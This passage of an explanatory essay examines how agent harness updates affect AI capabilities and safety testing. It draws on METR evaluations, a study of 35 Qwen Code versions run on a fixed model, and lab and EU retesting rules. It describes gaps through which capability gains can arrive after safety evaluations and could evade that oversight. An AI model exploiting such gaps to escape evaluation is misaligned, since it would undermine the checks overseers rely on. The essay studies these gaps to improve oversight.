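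These agents still failed more often than not at work of two to four hours, half a year after a model had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real jobs, and that the gap is growing. The agents and tasks differ between the two sources, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If he is right, a sudden gain on a benchmark may appear in practical work late or only in part.

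The 2026 record does show one clear trend break, in how fast Anthropic's new models improved. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied the company for eleven weeks. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research.

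Those researchers presumably use AI through harnesses, so a better harness could speed up the training of the next model. This route from infrastructure to ability would be slower than the one in the overhang argument, and it would produce new weights, which a developer has a reason to test.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

A record of harnesses with the model held fixed would be more direct evidence. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, assembled one. They first counted how often the developers of five open-source coding harnesses published new versions:

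| Program | Releases per week |
|---|---|
| OpenCode | 18.0 |
| Codex | 12.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code | 10.0 |
| OpenHands CLI | 1.5 |
| VS Code, an ordinary code editor | 0.8 |
| GitHub CLI, an ordinary command-line tool | 0.6 |

These counts seem to include previews and nightly builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 44 were stable, or roughly 1.5 a week. That is still fast, and most such programs update themselves or prompt users to update.

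Ben Sghaier and colleagues then ran 35 successive stable versions of Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each version attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. The average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend over time. The best version, one of the earliest, solved 39%, and the worst solved 23%.

The 16-point range probably reflects some real differences between versions. The two runs of a task with the same version agreed 87.7% of the time, and with that much variation between runs, chance would spread 35 equally good versions over about 10 points. Ranking one place higher is therefore little evidence that a version is better.

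Token use rose more clearly. The first nine versions used an average of 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used about 668,000. The standing instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and agents took 18% more turns, each of which resent the whole history. One version came out a day after its predecessor and solved the same 26% of tasks with 52% more tokens. Its changes included new search tools and a new way of presenting tool results to the model.

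That version had passed all the project's automatic checks, as had the other harmful changes that the researchers traced. Changes to context management, and to the part of the harness that communicates with the model, were most often associated with worse results. This fits the fault in Claude Code described earlier, where a change to context management made the agent forgetful. Versions with many new features tended to do somewhat better, though they used more tokens.

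The record counts against the idea that ordinary harness development regularly brings large gains, but it is weaker evidence about long-horizon coherence. None of the 50 tasks would take a person more than four hours, and probably few runs filled the context window. The researchers also stopped every run after ten minutes, which may have penalised later versions that worked more slowly. They used a modest model, whereas the strongest models have the most to gain according to the overhang argument.

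### Ability that arrives after the tests

Even if most harness updates do little, their frequency makes safety testing harder. If a developer releases a new model every three months and its harness gets one and a half stable updates a week, the harness goes through about 20 versions between models. A tester who examined the model with the first version has no direct evidence of how it behaves with the twentieth.

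Opus 4.5's result on CORE-Bench shows how wrong a test in a single harness can be. To guard against such errors, METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines ask evaluators to make a serious effort to bring out what a model can do, including fixing failures that need only a little more engineering. METR also recommends a safety margin for later improvements.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried two other harnesses and obtained OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR could not verify this assurance, which covered only known techniques and did not rule out new ones being invented soon afterward. METR's six-month forecast allowed for continued progress at the usual rate, and METR stated that a break in the trend could make the forecast wrong.

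The laboratories' frameworks have differed in how they treat software developed later. Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective training compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both triggers concern training, so a new memory system would not set off either. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, which it has since rewritten, called for a full new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Those methods could include better harnesses, but elapsed time triggered the assessment, not any particular change.

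OpenAI's April 2025 framework asked for tests with the best harnesses then available. It also applied to agent systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and to deployment changes, such as significant new features, that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. A big enough infrastructure change would meet that description, but OpenAI would decide whether it was big enough.

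The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on retesting. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for testing models with harnesses and tools equivalent to those that users will have. Signatories must update their risk report when a model's capabilities change materially, which can happen when it gains access to additional tools, or when there is a material change in how the model is built into AI systems. They must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

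A developer that added a much better memory to an existing model might have to reassess the model under the EU code. None of these documents, in the versions described, requires a new test after every harness update. But as the Qwen Code record shows, the developer may not know that an update is material until somebody has tested it.

As a relatively cheap routine test, the developer could run a fixed set of long tasks on every stable version and repeat the full safety tests if the score moved. With 50 tasks run twice each, and as much variation between runs as Qwen Code showed, chance would often shift the score by about 5 points, but a gain as large as those on ARC-AGI-3 would be obvious. The tasks would have to be long enough to include several handovers, which would make them expensive to run.

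This wouldn't cover harnesses that outsiders build. For those, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, applying protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If that level is a time horizon of 40 hours, and better software might double a model's time horizon before the next test, the measures should begin at 20 hours. It is hard to choose how large a factor to allow for. A buffer based on the average Qwen Code update would not have covered GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness.
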